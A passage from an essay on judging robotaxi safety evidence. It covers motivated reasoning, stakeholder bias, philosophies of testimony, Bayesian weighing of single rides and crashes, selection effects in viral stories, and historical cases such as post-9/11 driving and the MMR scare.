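Prior beliefs can themselves be the result of wishful thinking. Maguire and colleagues quote Kahan's argument that a person's desire to agree with their group can shape both what they already believe and how they treat new evidence. Someone who spent ten years accepting every story about a robotaxi blunder and dismissing every statistic would firmly believe that the cars are dangerous, and if he took that belief for granted, doubting the next favourable study would seem reasonable. An enthusiast who did the opposite would have the same problem. A prior belief justifies doubt only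 to the extent that it rests on good evidence. Caution was a sensible starting point in 2016, when there were few data on driverless cars, but someone who doubts their safety on city streets in 2026 needs to account for the data from Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles.

Andrew Little's 2024 model combines both influences. As Hemesath and Tepe describe it, people update their beliefs in the ordinary Bayesian way, except that they sometimes completely reject information that would lead to a less pleasant belief. Complete rejection may therefore be a sign of motivated reasoning. The sceptic in the example, who gave the company's report a little weight, is easier to defend than someone who gives no weight to any favourable study, whoever conducted it.

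### Does a political gap show motivated reasoning?

Americans' politics predict how they feel about self-driving cars, though not always in the same direction. *The Ideological Divide in Public Perceptions of Self-driving Cars* (Peng, 2020) analysed a nationally representative panel and found that conservatives and Republicans were more worried about the cars than liberals and Democrats, and more in favour of restricting them. Social conservatism accounted for most of the gap. *The politics of new driving technologies* (Mack, Miller and colleagues, 2021) used a 2017 survey of 776 people in Michigan and found that liberals and moderates were more willing than conservatives to ride in or own a self-driving car.

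In San Francisco, progressives are more sceptical than moderates. Nationally, YouGov found in May 2026 that Republicans were slightly more enthusiastic than Democrats.

Peng also found that people who knew more about driverless vehicles or about science were less worried. This link was weaker among social conservatives, which Peng takes as a sign that they may interpret new information in a way that supports their worldview.

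That is possible, but there are other explanations. Someone who trusts scientists and car companies less will reasonably be less reassured by what they say, as the sceptic in the Bayesian example was. Personality is another possible explanation. Mack and colleagues cite research suggesting that liberals tend to be more open to new experiences and conservatives more concerned about threats. Someone who dislikes novelty may not want to ride in a driverless car even if they read the crash data correctly.

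Some of the survey questions aren't about safety. A person can support strict regulation because they think companies should have to prove their products safe, or oppose robotaxis because of the jobs at stake. Both are judgements about what matters, and crash rates can't show that either is mistaken. The *Chronicle* asked San Franciscans whether self-driving cars were a good thing, so its poll can't show whether progressives and moderates disagree about how often the cars crash.

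To test for motivated reasoning, researchers need to give people with different politics the same evidence, reverse the result for half of them, and measure what all of them believed beforehand. Hemesath and Tepe did the first two and found that political ideology made little difference, at least in Germany.

Trust may matter more than politics in the United States too. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) divided 5,255 Americans in a Pew survey into four groups by their views of AI's risks. The more worried groups also saw driving hazards such as speeding and drunk driving as more serious problems in their communities. If their dislike of AI had shaped their view of road safety, they would have had more reason to play down the dangers of human drivers. How the groups compared AI with human drivers depended on their trust in AI, not only on how worried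 they were.

Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become tied to group loyalty. Questions about self-driving cars still could, especially if national politicians take opposite sides. But the gap reverses between one survey and another and nearly disappears in a third, so the surveys give little reason to think this has already happened.

### Who has a stake, and do they apply one standard?

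Almost everyone who argues about self-driving cars in public has something to gain or lose. Waymo and Tesla want customers and permission to operate. Their shareholders want the share price to rise, while investors who have bet against Tesla profit if it falls. Professional drivers may lose their jobs. Safety campaigners depend on public concern for attention and donations. An enthusiast with no money at stake may have spent years telling friends that the technology would work, and may not want to be proved wrong.

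We can't observe people's motives, but we can ask whether they would accept the same kind of evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion.

After the first Autopilot death in 2016, Tesla compared its one death in 130 million miles with the national average, although one death is too few to estimate a rate. If the death had come after 50 million miles, the same comparison would have made Autopilot look nearly twice as deadly as ordinary driving, and Tesla could have raised that objection itself.

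Tesla also relied on a statistic that turned out to be unsound. In January 2017 NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Tesla repeated the claim after a driver died using Autopilot in March 2018. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued to obtain the data and reported in 2019 that most of the cars had incomplete mileage records. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. Tesla had supplied the mileage data, so it was well placed to check the figure before quoting it.

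Critics of Tesla shouldn't rely on the 59% figure either. It comes from about an eighth of the cars, and nobody selected them to represent the rest. Anyone who rejects the 40% figure because of missing mileage can't consistently treat the remaining cars as a representative sample.

Waymo's supporters complain when people judge it by a few videos. But the company relied on only eleven cases when it stressed that nobody had been hurt in its closed-lane incidents on freeways. It would surely have rejected so small a sample if a critic had used it to show that the cars were dangerous.

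In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, released a video of a Tesla repeatedly hitting a child-sized mannequin. The group said the car was using Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a driver-assistance system. Tesla's supporters objected that the campaigners had staged the test and might not have had the system switched on. Some supporters then filmed their own tests, in which the cars stopped. One of these tests used real children, and YouTube removed the video.

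Both sides chose the conditions and which footage to publish, so neither side's video shows how often the cars stop for a child. Supporters who noticed this problem in the campaigners' video should also have noticed it in their own.

Critics can reasonably learn more from a video of one collision than from a video of one successful stop, as long as they conclude only that the system can fail. If the system really was on, even one collision shows that it can fail to stop, whereas one successful stop doesn't show that it always will.

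In 2023 the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed a California bill to require a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck. The governor vetoed it. The union argued that the rule would protect both jobs and the public. The jobs argument doesn't depend on crash data, but the safety argument assumes that a human supervisor makes such a truck safer. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a supervisor, who was looking at a phone, so this assumption needs evidence just as much as a company's claim that the truck is safe without one.

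Applying different standards of evidence isn't always a sign of bias. A regulator may need strong evidence to allow a new kind of truck but only moderate evidence to suspend it, because a wrong approval could kill people and a wrong suspension mostly costs money. This is less true if the truck would have replaced more dangerous drivers. Such standards are for deciding what to do under uncertainty, and it is a mistake to treat them as findings by saying that the evidence shows a vehicle is dangerous when it only fails to show that the vehicle is safe.

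People can also have good reasons to trust a source more or less depending on what it reports. A company has an incentive to publish good results and hide bad ones, so a bad result it publishes deserves more trust than a good one. But concerns about sample size, missing mileage or the choice of roads apply regardless of who benefits from the result, so someone who raises them against unwelcome studies should also raise them against welcome ones.

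### Why an interest doesn't refute a claim

People often try to settle disputes about self-driving cars by pointing out who pays the person making a claim. This can show that the claim is weak evidence, but not that it is false.

If Waymo would call its cars safe whether or not they were, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and hearing it shouldn't change our opinion of their safety. It would be evidence that the cars are dangerous only if Waymo were more likely to call them safe when they weren't.

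Waymo has also published data that other people can examine, whatever they think of the company. Researchers at IIHS made their own comparison and still found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Waymo's interest in the result was a good reason to make an independent comparison, but nobody could have predicted the outcome from that interest.

Critics can have a stake in the debate too. Dan O'Dowd, who founded the Dawn Project, also runs Green Hills Software, which sells software to carmakers. Tesla's supporters were right to mention this, because it gives him a possible reason to make a rival look bad. But we can't infer from it whether the car would have stopped for a child. Drivers worried about their jobs also have a stake, but they may notice real faults that a company would rather not discuss, because they spend all day on the same streets as its cars.

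A claim can't be rejected just because its source has an interest in the outcome, or almost all the evidence would have to be rejected. Even IIHS has ties to insurers and to Waymo. Academic researchers may accept industry grants, and journalists benefit from alarming stories. Most people with no connection to the subject lack the data or the expertise to study it.

Knowing someone's interest helps us decide what to check. A company is most likely to slant its account through choices that outsiders can't easily see, such as how to describe a crash, which human drivers to use for comparison or which roads to leave out. A union or campaign group is most likely to slant its account through the examples it picks. We have more reason to believe people when they say something that harms their own interest. Waymo, for example, had little reason to admit in November 2026 that it could not yet fix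 the closed-lane problem unless this was true.

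## What can a ride or an eyewitness report establish, and how should it be weighed?

A passenger who describes riding in a driverless taxi usually has less to gain from her story than a company has from its safety record. She may say that the car drove through a row of cones, or that it has taken her to work a hundred times without a problem. Listeners can be right to believe her and still conclude too much, because an honest report that something happened once is very weak evidence of how often it happens.

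### Do we need a reason to believe a witness?

Plato doubted that anyone could gain knowledge from a witness. In a passage that Burnyeat discusses in *How do I know?*, a jury hears about a crime from people who saw it and reaches the right verdict. Plato held that the jurors still don't know who did it, because "only an eyewitness could know". By that standard, nobody could gain knowledge of a robotaxi crash from a passenger's report, and we would know almost nothing about history.

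Most philosophers now accept that people can learn from testimony, but they disagree about what gives a listener the right to believe it. In *Of Miracles*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts, so we should trust them less when experience gives us reason to. He was suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. He also thought that people pass on extraordinary stories too readily because they enjoy surprise and wonder, which may also apply to stories about a driverless taxi going round in circles.

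Hume argued that testimony for an event becomes weaker the more unusual the event is. When someone reported a miracle, he asked whether it was more likely that the miracle had happened or that the witness was deceived or lying. The same comparison works for rare events in traffic, where we can believe a report of a very rare event if false reports of it are rarer than true ones. Suppose a driverless taxi enters a closed lane on one ride in 100,000, and half of the passengers involved post about it. Suppose also that one ride in a million leads to a false post, because the passenger lied or misread the scene. Ten million rides would then produce 50 true posts and 10 false ones, so such a post would have an 83% chance of being true.

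Hume's rule works less well for events unlike anything the listener has experienced. He describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost and who, Hume says, "reasoned justly", although the accounts were true. Our experience of driving comes almost entirely from human drivers. Someone who relied on that experience in October 2023 might have dismissed a true report that a Cruise robotaxi had hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then driven on with her underneath. Reports of mistakes unlike those human drivers make deserve more patience than Hume's rule allows.

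The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that listeners need no evidence that a witness is reliable before believing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, he held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that they have some sense of when not to believe them. Reid thought we could trust other people as we trust our eyes, unless we have a reason not to.

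Coady (1992) defended a similar position in his book *Testimony*. According to *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony*, his main objection to Hume is that no individual has checked more than a tiny fraction of what other people have told them. When Hume says that "we" have found testimony reliable, he is relying on other people's reports, which is what he is trying to justify. Coady also argued that nobody could learn a language if most reports were false. According to the review, this does not establish that testimony is reliable in general, because even on Coady's account, communication requires people to be right and honest only about what they can plainly observe. They could still be badly wrong about theoretical matters.

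In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) takes a position between Hume's and Reid's. She accepts that nobody could check testimony as a whole, but denies that anyone has to. A listener instead needs grounds for trusting this speaker, about this subject, on this occasion. The listener has to judge whether the speaker is sincere and whether she is competent, meaning that she would be right if she sincerely said such a thing. Listeners can do much of this without noticing, by picking up on a speaker's tone and manner.

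Fricker allows listeners to assume that a speaker is sincere as long as they stay alert for signs of deceit. They can also assume that the speaker is competent, but only about things people nearly always get right, such as what they can see around them, what they had for breakfast or where they work. On subjects where people are often wrong, listeners need specific evidence that the speaker knows the subject.

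Fricker may be too confident about detecting lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological research suggesting that people are not very good at detecting false testimony, although some researchers dispute this. A written post gives readers even fewer clues because it has no tone of voice. Critics of Reid's position ask whether we should believe a random blogger just because we have no particular reason for doubt. It seems sensible to want some support for an anonymous post about a robotaxi, such as a time and place that other people could check.

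The distinction between subjects is more useful for judging reports about driverless cars, because passengers often mix observations with conclusions:

| What a passenger says | Can we assume she is competent? |
|---|---|
| "The car drove past the cones into a closed lane." | Yes, if she was looking out of the window |
| "We were doing at least 50." | Only roughly, unless she saw the speed on a screen |
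| "It never saw the cyclist." | No, because she can't tell whether the car failed to detect the cyclist or misjudged his path |
| "These cars are dangerous." | No, because she would need to know how often they crash |

The last row also applies to an enthusiast who says the cars are safer than any human taxi driver. We can believe that all his rides went well without accepting his comparison, because he can't establish it from his own rides.

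### From one event to how often it happens

A perfectly reliable witness to an event establishes that it happened at least once. To work out how often it happens, we also need to know how many times it could have happened and didn't. When Elliot Slade described his Waymo driving into a construction zone, he was in a good position to know what the car had done, but not how many other cars had handled the same zone correctly.

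A passenger's experience is good evidence about things that happen often. If a car brakes too sharply on one ride in ten, someone who takes 20 rides has an 88% chance of experiencing it at least once. She can also learn whether the car usually stops in convenient places and how it handles her street. But if a fault appears on one ride in 1,000, she has only a 2% chance of encountering it in 20 rides. If she takes 20 rides without encountering a fault, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, that it occurs on more than about 14% of rides.

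Crashes are too rare for anyone to tell by riding whether Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. At the rates IIHS found, a police-reportable crash would happen on about one five-mile ride in 156,000 in Waymo's driverless cars, and one in 49,000 with human drivers. A person who took two rides a day would go an average of 214 years before a crash at the lower rate and 67 years at the higher one.

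### Learning from experience and learning from description

People also choose differently depending on whether they learn about a risk by experiencing it or by reading about it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid. They then chose one for a real payment.

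In the problem most like a rare accident, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The risky option was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who clicked the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read descriptions acted as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while students who learned from experience acted as if those outcomes were less likely.

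Small samples explain much of this. The students typically clicked only about 15 times per problem, split between the two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. In the gamble with the rare loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected chose the risky option, compared with 6 of the other 13.

The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome, so that it appears twice on average. About 285 people will see it exactly twice and 323 will see it more often, but 392 will see it once or never. More people will therefore underestimate a rare outcome than overestimate it, even if they all remember perfectly what they saw.

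Hertwig and colleagues thought that people also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. Giving recent draws more weight would further reduce the influence of a rare outcome, since it is unlikely to have happened recently.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that unlucky sampling could explain the gap, so the experiment might not show anything new about how people weigh what they have seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. This dispute matters for the psychology of choice but hardly at all for robotaxis, because almost every rider will experience no crashes and so would feel reassured even if they weighed their experience perfectly.

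Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the difference could explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen. Regular robotaxi passengers and people who only read about the cars may disagree for a similar reason. The comparison is loose, though, because the rare outcomes in the experiment had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, thousands of times higher than that of a crash on a Waymo ride, and because news reports of crashes seldom give readers any probability.

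### Does taking a ride change people's minds?

Having ridden in a self-driving car is the strongest predictor of feeling comfortable with one, according to TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a survey of 8,567 Americans. Overall, 24.7% would feel comfortable riding alone in one, and 16.1% would feel comfortable sharing one with strangers. People who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding alone, and more than four times as likely to feel comfortable sharing.

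Having ridden in a driverless car can predict comfort with the idea without causing it, because people who already like the idea are more likely to try it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, about 5% of Americans had taken a ride, and 40% of them said they would be comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of those who had not. If riding had changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as everyone else to have ridden (30% compared with 3.2%).

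The difference is large, but self-selection could explain much of it. Someone who dreads the cars will rarely order one, especially when ordinary taxis are available. Where people live probably matters too, since San Francisco residents can easily take a ride and may also like new technology more than most Americans do. These surveys can't show whether self-selection explains the whole gap.

Familiarity without riding shows a similar pattern. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed a 2021 survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies had been testing self-driving cars. Car owners who were extremely familiar with the technology rated its safety 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who were not familiar with it at all. Many of the owners who knew the technology well had presumably learned about it because it interested them,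 so the same problem arises.

Some researchers deal with this by questioning the same people before and after a ride. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* describes experiments in which people who had never ridden in a self-driving car gave their opinion of the cars' safety and then took a ride. *Ride experience in automated minibuses* describes another experiment in Helmond, in the Netherlands, where a minibus was on trial between a railway station and a new district in early 2021. Before and after riding in it, participants chose between the minibus, a car, an ordinary bus and a bicycle for getting to or from the station. These choices were hypothetical, but they are closer to real behaviour than answers to a question about comfort.

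A study of this kind can show that the same people changed their answers, but the change might not occur in the wider public, because people who are terrified of the cars are unlikely to volunteer. If researchers study only successful rides, they also miss how people react to bad ones, which some riders would have if a company gave free rides to everyone. A stronger test would offer rides to a randomly chosen half of a city's residents, then compare everyone who received an offer, including those who refused, with everyone who didn't.

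Even if riding in self-driving cars makes people more comfortable with them, that comfort isn't evidence that the cars are safe. A smooth ride can correct a mistaken belief that the cars lurch about or get lost, but it can't justify much more confidence that they won't crash.

### How much should a clean ride or a crash change our minds?

Suppose a new driverless fleet crashes either 1.28 times per million miles, like Waymo's cars in *Rise of the machines*, or 4.06 times, like human drivers, and we know nothing else about it. We can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a passenger's experience should shift our opinion. If we assume, as RAND did for deaths, that crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving m million miles without a crash is e^(−rm), where r is the number of crashes per million miles.

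A passenger takes 1,000 rides of five miles each, or 0.005 million miles, and none of them ends in a crash. The probability of this is:

- At the lower rate: e^(−1.28 × 0.005) = 99.4%
- At the higher rate: e^(−4.06 × 0.005) = 98.0%

Dividing 99.4% by 98.0% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.014 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a 50.3% chance of being correct. The passenger would need about 79,000 clean rides to reach odds of 3 to 1, which would take more than a century at two rides a day.

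If at least one of the 1,000 rides ends in a crash, the evidence is much stronger. The probability of that is 0.64% at the lower rate and 2.01% at the higher one, so the likelihood ratio is about 3 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. Someone who was undecided between the two rates should then think there is about a 76% chance that the fleet crashes as often as human drivers. It takes about 83,000 crash-free five-mile rides to offset one crash.

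It is therefore reasonable for a passenger with little other information to become more worried after a crash. But much more information is available about Waymo's fleet. IIHS counted 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, so one more would raise the rate only from 1.28 to 1.30 per million miles. It now takes the company's cars about 17 hours to drive the roughly 415,000 miles needed to offset one crash.

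A witness who can say who hit whom provides more information than one who says only that there was a crash. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 0.26 times per million miles, and human-driven cars 0.43 times. Being hit from behind is therefore only 1.7 times as likely with a fleet that drives like a human as with one that matches Waymo's record. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 0.04 times per million miles, and human drivers did so 0.43 times. Rear-ending the car ahead is therefore about 11 times as likely with the fleet that drives like a human. This second ratio rests on only two Waymo crashes, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 50.

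Now suppose the evidence is a news report that at least one car in a fleet crashed last week. The fleet drives four million miles a week, so we would expect 5.1 crashes a week at the lower rate and 16.2 at the higher rate. The probability of at least one crash in a week is 99.4% at the lower rate and more than 99.99% at the higher rate, so the report gives us almost no reason to favour either rate.

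| Evidence | Probability at 1.28 per million miles | Probability at 4.06 per million miles | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger's 1,000 rides without a crash | 99.4% | 98.0% | 1.014 to 1 for the lower rate |
| At least one crash in those 1,000 rides | 0.64% | 2.01% | About 3 to 1 for the higher rate |
| At least one crash in a week across the fleet | 99.4% | Over 99.99% | 1.006 to 1 for the higher rate |

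A vivid news report of one crash barely changes the odds between the two rates, but a count of the week's crashes can settle the question. Five crashes would favour the lower rate by about 210 to 1, and 16 would favour the higher rate by more than 1,500 to 1.

### Why a large fleet can supply endless true stories

How strongly a crash supports the higher rate depends on how we heard about it. Imagine 1,000 people who each take 1,000 rides. At the lower rate about six of them will have a crash, and at the higher rate about 20. If we choose one of these people before knowing what happened, and she turns out to have had a crash, that favors the higher rate by about 3 to 1. If we hear from her only because she had a crash, her story is almost no evidence for the higher rate, since somebody would have had a story like it at either rate.

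Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, demonstrated this on his readers in Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015). He begins with a long list of news stories about cardiologists who performed needless operations for money, harassed colleagues or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. He then admits that he picked cardiologists more or less at random, after one yelled at him for calling late at night about a patient. He says he knows of no evidence that they are worse than anyone else.

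The title refers to what Alyssa Vance called the "Chinese robber fallacy", which means attacking one group for a problem that is no more common in that group than in others. China has more than a billion people, so if one in 1,000 were a robber, a hostile writer could give a million true examples without showing that Chinese people are unusually likely to be robbers. People who know not to generalise from one example may not realise that a million selected examples can be just as worthless.

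Slate Star Codex also asks readers to judge from the stories they have heard whether police brutality is common in America, and then to guess how many police officers there are. Someone who guessed 100,000 and learned that there were 500,000 would have to cut their estimate of the rate by 80%. Anyone with a firm opinion about the rate but no idea of the number of officers has probably relied on the stories alone. The same test works for robotaxis, since few people who have seen a dozen videos of mistakes could say whether the cars complete thousands or hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

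A fleet driving four million miles a week at the lower crash rate would have about 266 police-reportable crashes a year. A critic could post a new, genuine crash every weekday, even though the fleet crashes less than a third as often as human drivers. An enthusiast could post smooth rides just as often without running out, even if the fleet were far more dangerous than human drivers. Because each person chooses what to post based on what they are looking for, neither set of posts would show how safe the fleet is.

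We can partly guard against this by deciding whose experience to consider before we know what it was. Someone who asks ten friends how their last robotaxi ride went has a tiny sample, but didn't choose the friends based on how their rides went. Ten posts that spread widely on social media are a much worse guide, because people shared them for being unusual.

### When should a single case count heavily?

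A single case does little to show whether a crash rate is high or low, but it can settle other kinds of dispute.

One true counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens. If a company says that its cars always stop for school buses, a video of one failing to stop refutes the claim. Likewise, if a critic says that driverless cars can't cope with heavy rain, one uneventful trip through a storm refutes that. Either side can then fall back on a weaker claim, such as that the cars nearly always stop or usually fail in the rain, and testing that claim requires a rate. The refutation also depends on the report being true, so an edited or staged video would prove nothing.

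A single case can also expose a fault that every car shares. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that a new version of the software can't recognise a certain kind of lane closure. If it can't, a car will enter half of the closures it meets, and if it can, only one in 1,000. If a car then drives into the first such closure it meets, that outcome is 500 times as likely with the fault as without it, so the probability of the fault rises from 1% to about 83%. We would learn little about other drivers from one human who made the same mistake, because human drivers don't run the same software.

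This reasoning can fail in the same way that a story from a large fleet can. If the cars had already met 1,000 such closures, even sound software would have had a 63% chance of at least one mistake. Learning only that a mistake had occurred would favour the fault over sound software by just 1.6 to 1. So we need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly, and usually only the company has that number.

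Engineers can also find out by recreating the scene in a simulator, running the same software through it many times, and varying the position of the cones or the light. If the car keeps driving in, they have found a repeatable fault, and it no longer matters how unusual the original report was or why it became famous. The report was mainly useful for showing them where to look, which is a good reason for companies and regulators to investigate individual complaints even when the average crash rate is very low.

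A single case can reveal a harm that nobody was counting. Waymo's crash figures leave out collisions in which nothing touched its car, such as the one near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, and they would still leave them out however many more miles its cars drove. Or suppose a passenger reports that strangers surrounded her taxi at night and that it stayed where it was because the software would not drive towards people. Crash rates would not include the incident because there was no crash. Her report can't show how common such incidents are, but it is a good reason to start counting them.

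### Why do courts want evidence about the individual case?

Courts often seem to prefer a witness to a statistic, which might suggest that the rest of us should too. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed the example of a driver who swerves at night to avoid a taxi weaving across the road, crashes and is injured. The driver can't tell which company the taxi belonged to, but six of the ten taxis in town that night were Red Cab's and the rest were Green Cab's, so there is a 60% chance that the taxi was Red Cab's. In civil cases a claimant usually has to show only that her claim is more likely than not to be true, yet it seems wrong to make Red Cab pay on this evidence alone.

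Holding Red Cab liable would seem much more acceptable if a witness reported seeing a red taxi, even if the witness was no more than 60% reliable. Thomson argues that this is because the witness's evidence is causally connected to the crash. If the taxi was red, its colour caused the witness to say so, whereas Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection to the crash.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a related explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call evidence *sensitive* if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. If the taxi had been green, the witness would probably have said "green", but Red Cab would still have owned six of the ten taxis. They argued that sensitivity matters to the law mainly because of incentives. If courts relied on market share, Red Cab would have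 to pay for every crash by an unidentified taxi, however carefully its drivers drove, and Green Cab would never have to pay for one.

This is a good reason for a court to demand individual evidence before it makes somebody pay, but statistics are still relevant to what probably happened. Suppose one company owns 90% of a city's robotaxis and a small rival owns the rest. A witness who identifies the right company 80% of the time says the rival's car caused a crash. In 100 such crashes, the witness would correctly name the rival in 8 and wrongly name it in 18, so there is only a 31% chance that the rival was responsible. A court that ignored fleet sizes would probably blame the wrong company.

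The demand for individual evidence also doesn't apply to estimating risk. A court has to decide who was responsible for one past event, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver is judging a future ride. No one has witnessed that ride, so the passenger wants to know how often each crashes.

Crash rates pass the test that Enoch and colleagues propose, as long as the question is about the fleet. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, researchers would very probably have counted many more crashes. Like Red Cab's market share, a story about one crash in a large fleet fails the test when the question is about risk, because we would almost certainly have heard such a story however safe the cars were.

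The reverse mistake is to use a crash rate to decide who was to blame for a particular crash. A company whose cars crash 68% less often than human drivers may still have caused the crash in a particular case. The judge needs the car's recordings and witness testimony to decide, and the fleet's average crash rate is close to irrelevant.

A passenger can still get a better estimate than the average by using what she knows about her trip. If her route includes a freeway with overnight roadworks, the figures for city streets are a poor guide, and a few reports of cars entering closed lanes may be the most relevant evidence she has.

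## When have single cases misled the public about other technologies, and when were they right?

People have also had to decide whether to trust alarming cases or reassuring averages about aircraft, medicines and power stations, and in some of these cases we now know who was right. Americans who drove instead of flying after September 2001 probably put themselves in more danger. Doctors who blamed thalidomide for a cluster of malformed babies in 1961 were right, although the drug had a reputation for being unusually safe.

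### Driving instead of flying

On 11 September 2001, terrorists hijacked and crashed four airliners, killing about 3,000 people. Until then, flying had been much safer than driving. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) cites an estimate by Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan that a nonstop flight carried about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles, which made a 600-mile drive about 50 times as dangerous as flying the same route. Travellers could reasonably have feared that more attacks would make the old average useless, but Sivak and Flannagan calculated that attacks on the scale of 11 September would have had to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving.

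Americans flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Road traffic had been growing by 0.9% a year, but it grew by about 3% over the 12 months after the September 11 attacks. The increase was largest on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. Growth in driving slowed again after a year.

Gigerenzer estimated how many people died as a result by comparing each month's fatal crashes with the average for the same month in 1996–2000. He added nine crashes a month to that average because fatal crashes in 2001 were already slightly above average before September.

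- October to December 2001: 317 more fatal crashes than expected
- January to September 2002: 1,188 more
- Total: 1,505 fatal crashes × 1.06 deaths per crash ≈ 1,595 deaths

Gigerenzer's figure is about six times the 256 people who died aboard the four planes. Fatal crashes were above the baseline in all 12 months, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the extra driving can't easily explain the whole increase. Traffic grew about two percentage points faster than before. If fatal crashes had risen in proportion, there would have been roughly 750 more, half of Gigerenzer's figure. Even 750 is probably too high, because interstates have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

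Other researchers have reached very different totals. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalysed the last three months of 2001 and found no significant national increase in miles driven or in deaths. But they found more deaths in the Northeast, and more fatal crashes involving alcohol or drugs, and suggested that stress had made people near the attacks drive worse. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, accounted for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and estimated 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001. Gigerenzer's method gives a total of about 336 for the last three months of 2001.

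Critics also said that *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* may commit an *ecological fallacy*, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. National figures can't show that the people who died on the road would otherwise have flown. Some of those who did switch may have done so to avoid the new security queues rather than because they feared terrorism. Avoiding planes probably led to more deaths, because many people drove more and driving was more dangerous, but the figure of 1,595 is much less certain than its precision suggests.

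Avoiding a frightening technology does this kind of harm only if people replace it with something more dangerous. After bombs on four Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months. But *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found no increase in fatal road accidents. According to Gigerenzer, highway traffic fell, possibly because Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport.

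### Vaccines and autism

In February 1998 the *Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel problems. The parents of eight of them linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella.

Parents can be right about when they noticed a change and still be wrong about its cause. Children usually receive their first MMR dose soon after their first birthday, around the age when many parents first notice signs of autism. Suppose a country vaccinates 600,000 children a year, 1% of them are autistic, and their parents first notice signs at times spread evenly over the two years after vaccination. Even if the vaccine had no effect, about 250 families a year would notice the first signs within a month of the vaccination, so anyone looking for a dozen such families could easily find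 them.

In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008.

Researchers could properly test the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism because some countries record every child's vaccinations and diagnoses. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children and reported in 2019 that vaccinated children were 7% less likely to receive an autism diagnosis than unvaccinated ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from 15% less likely to 2% more likely, so any increase in risk is probably very small. In 2010 the *Lancet* retracted the paper that described the original cases, and the journalist Brian Deer showed that it had misreported the children's medical histories.

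Reports of vaccine injury are sometimes right, however. In 1999 an American reporting system received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants who had been given RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus. Health officials suspended its use that July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. These reports were no more representative than the parents' accounts of autism, but officials treated them as a reason to investigate. Controlled studies later confirmed the danger, at roughly one additional case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants.

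### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

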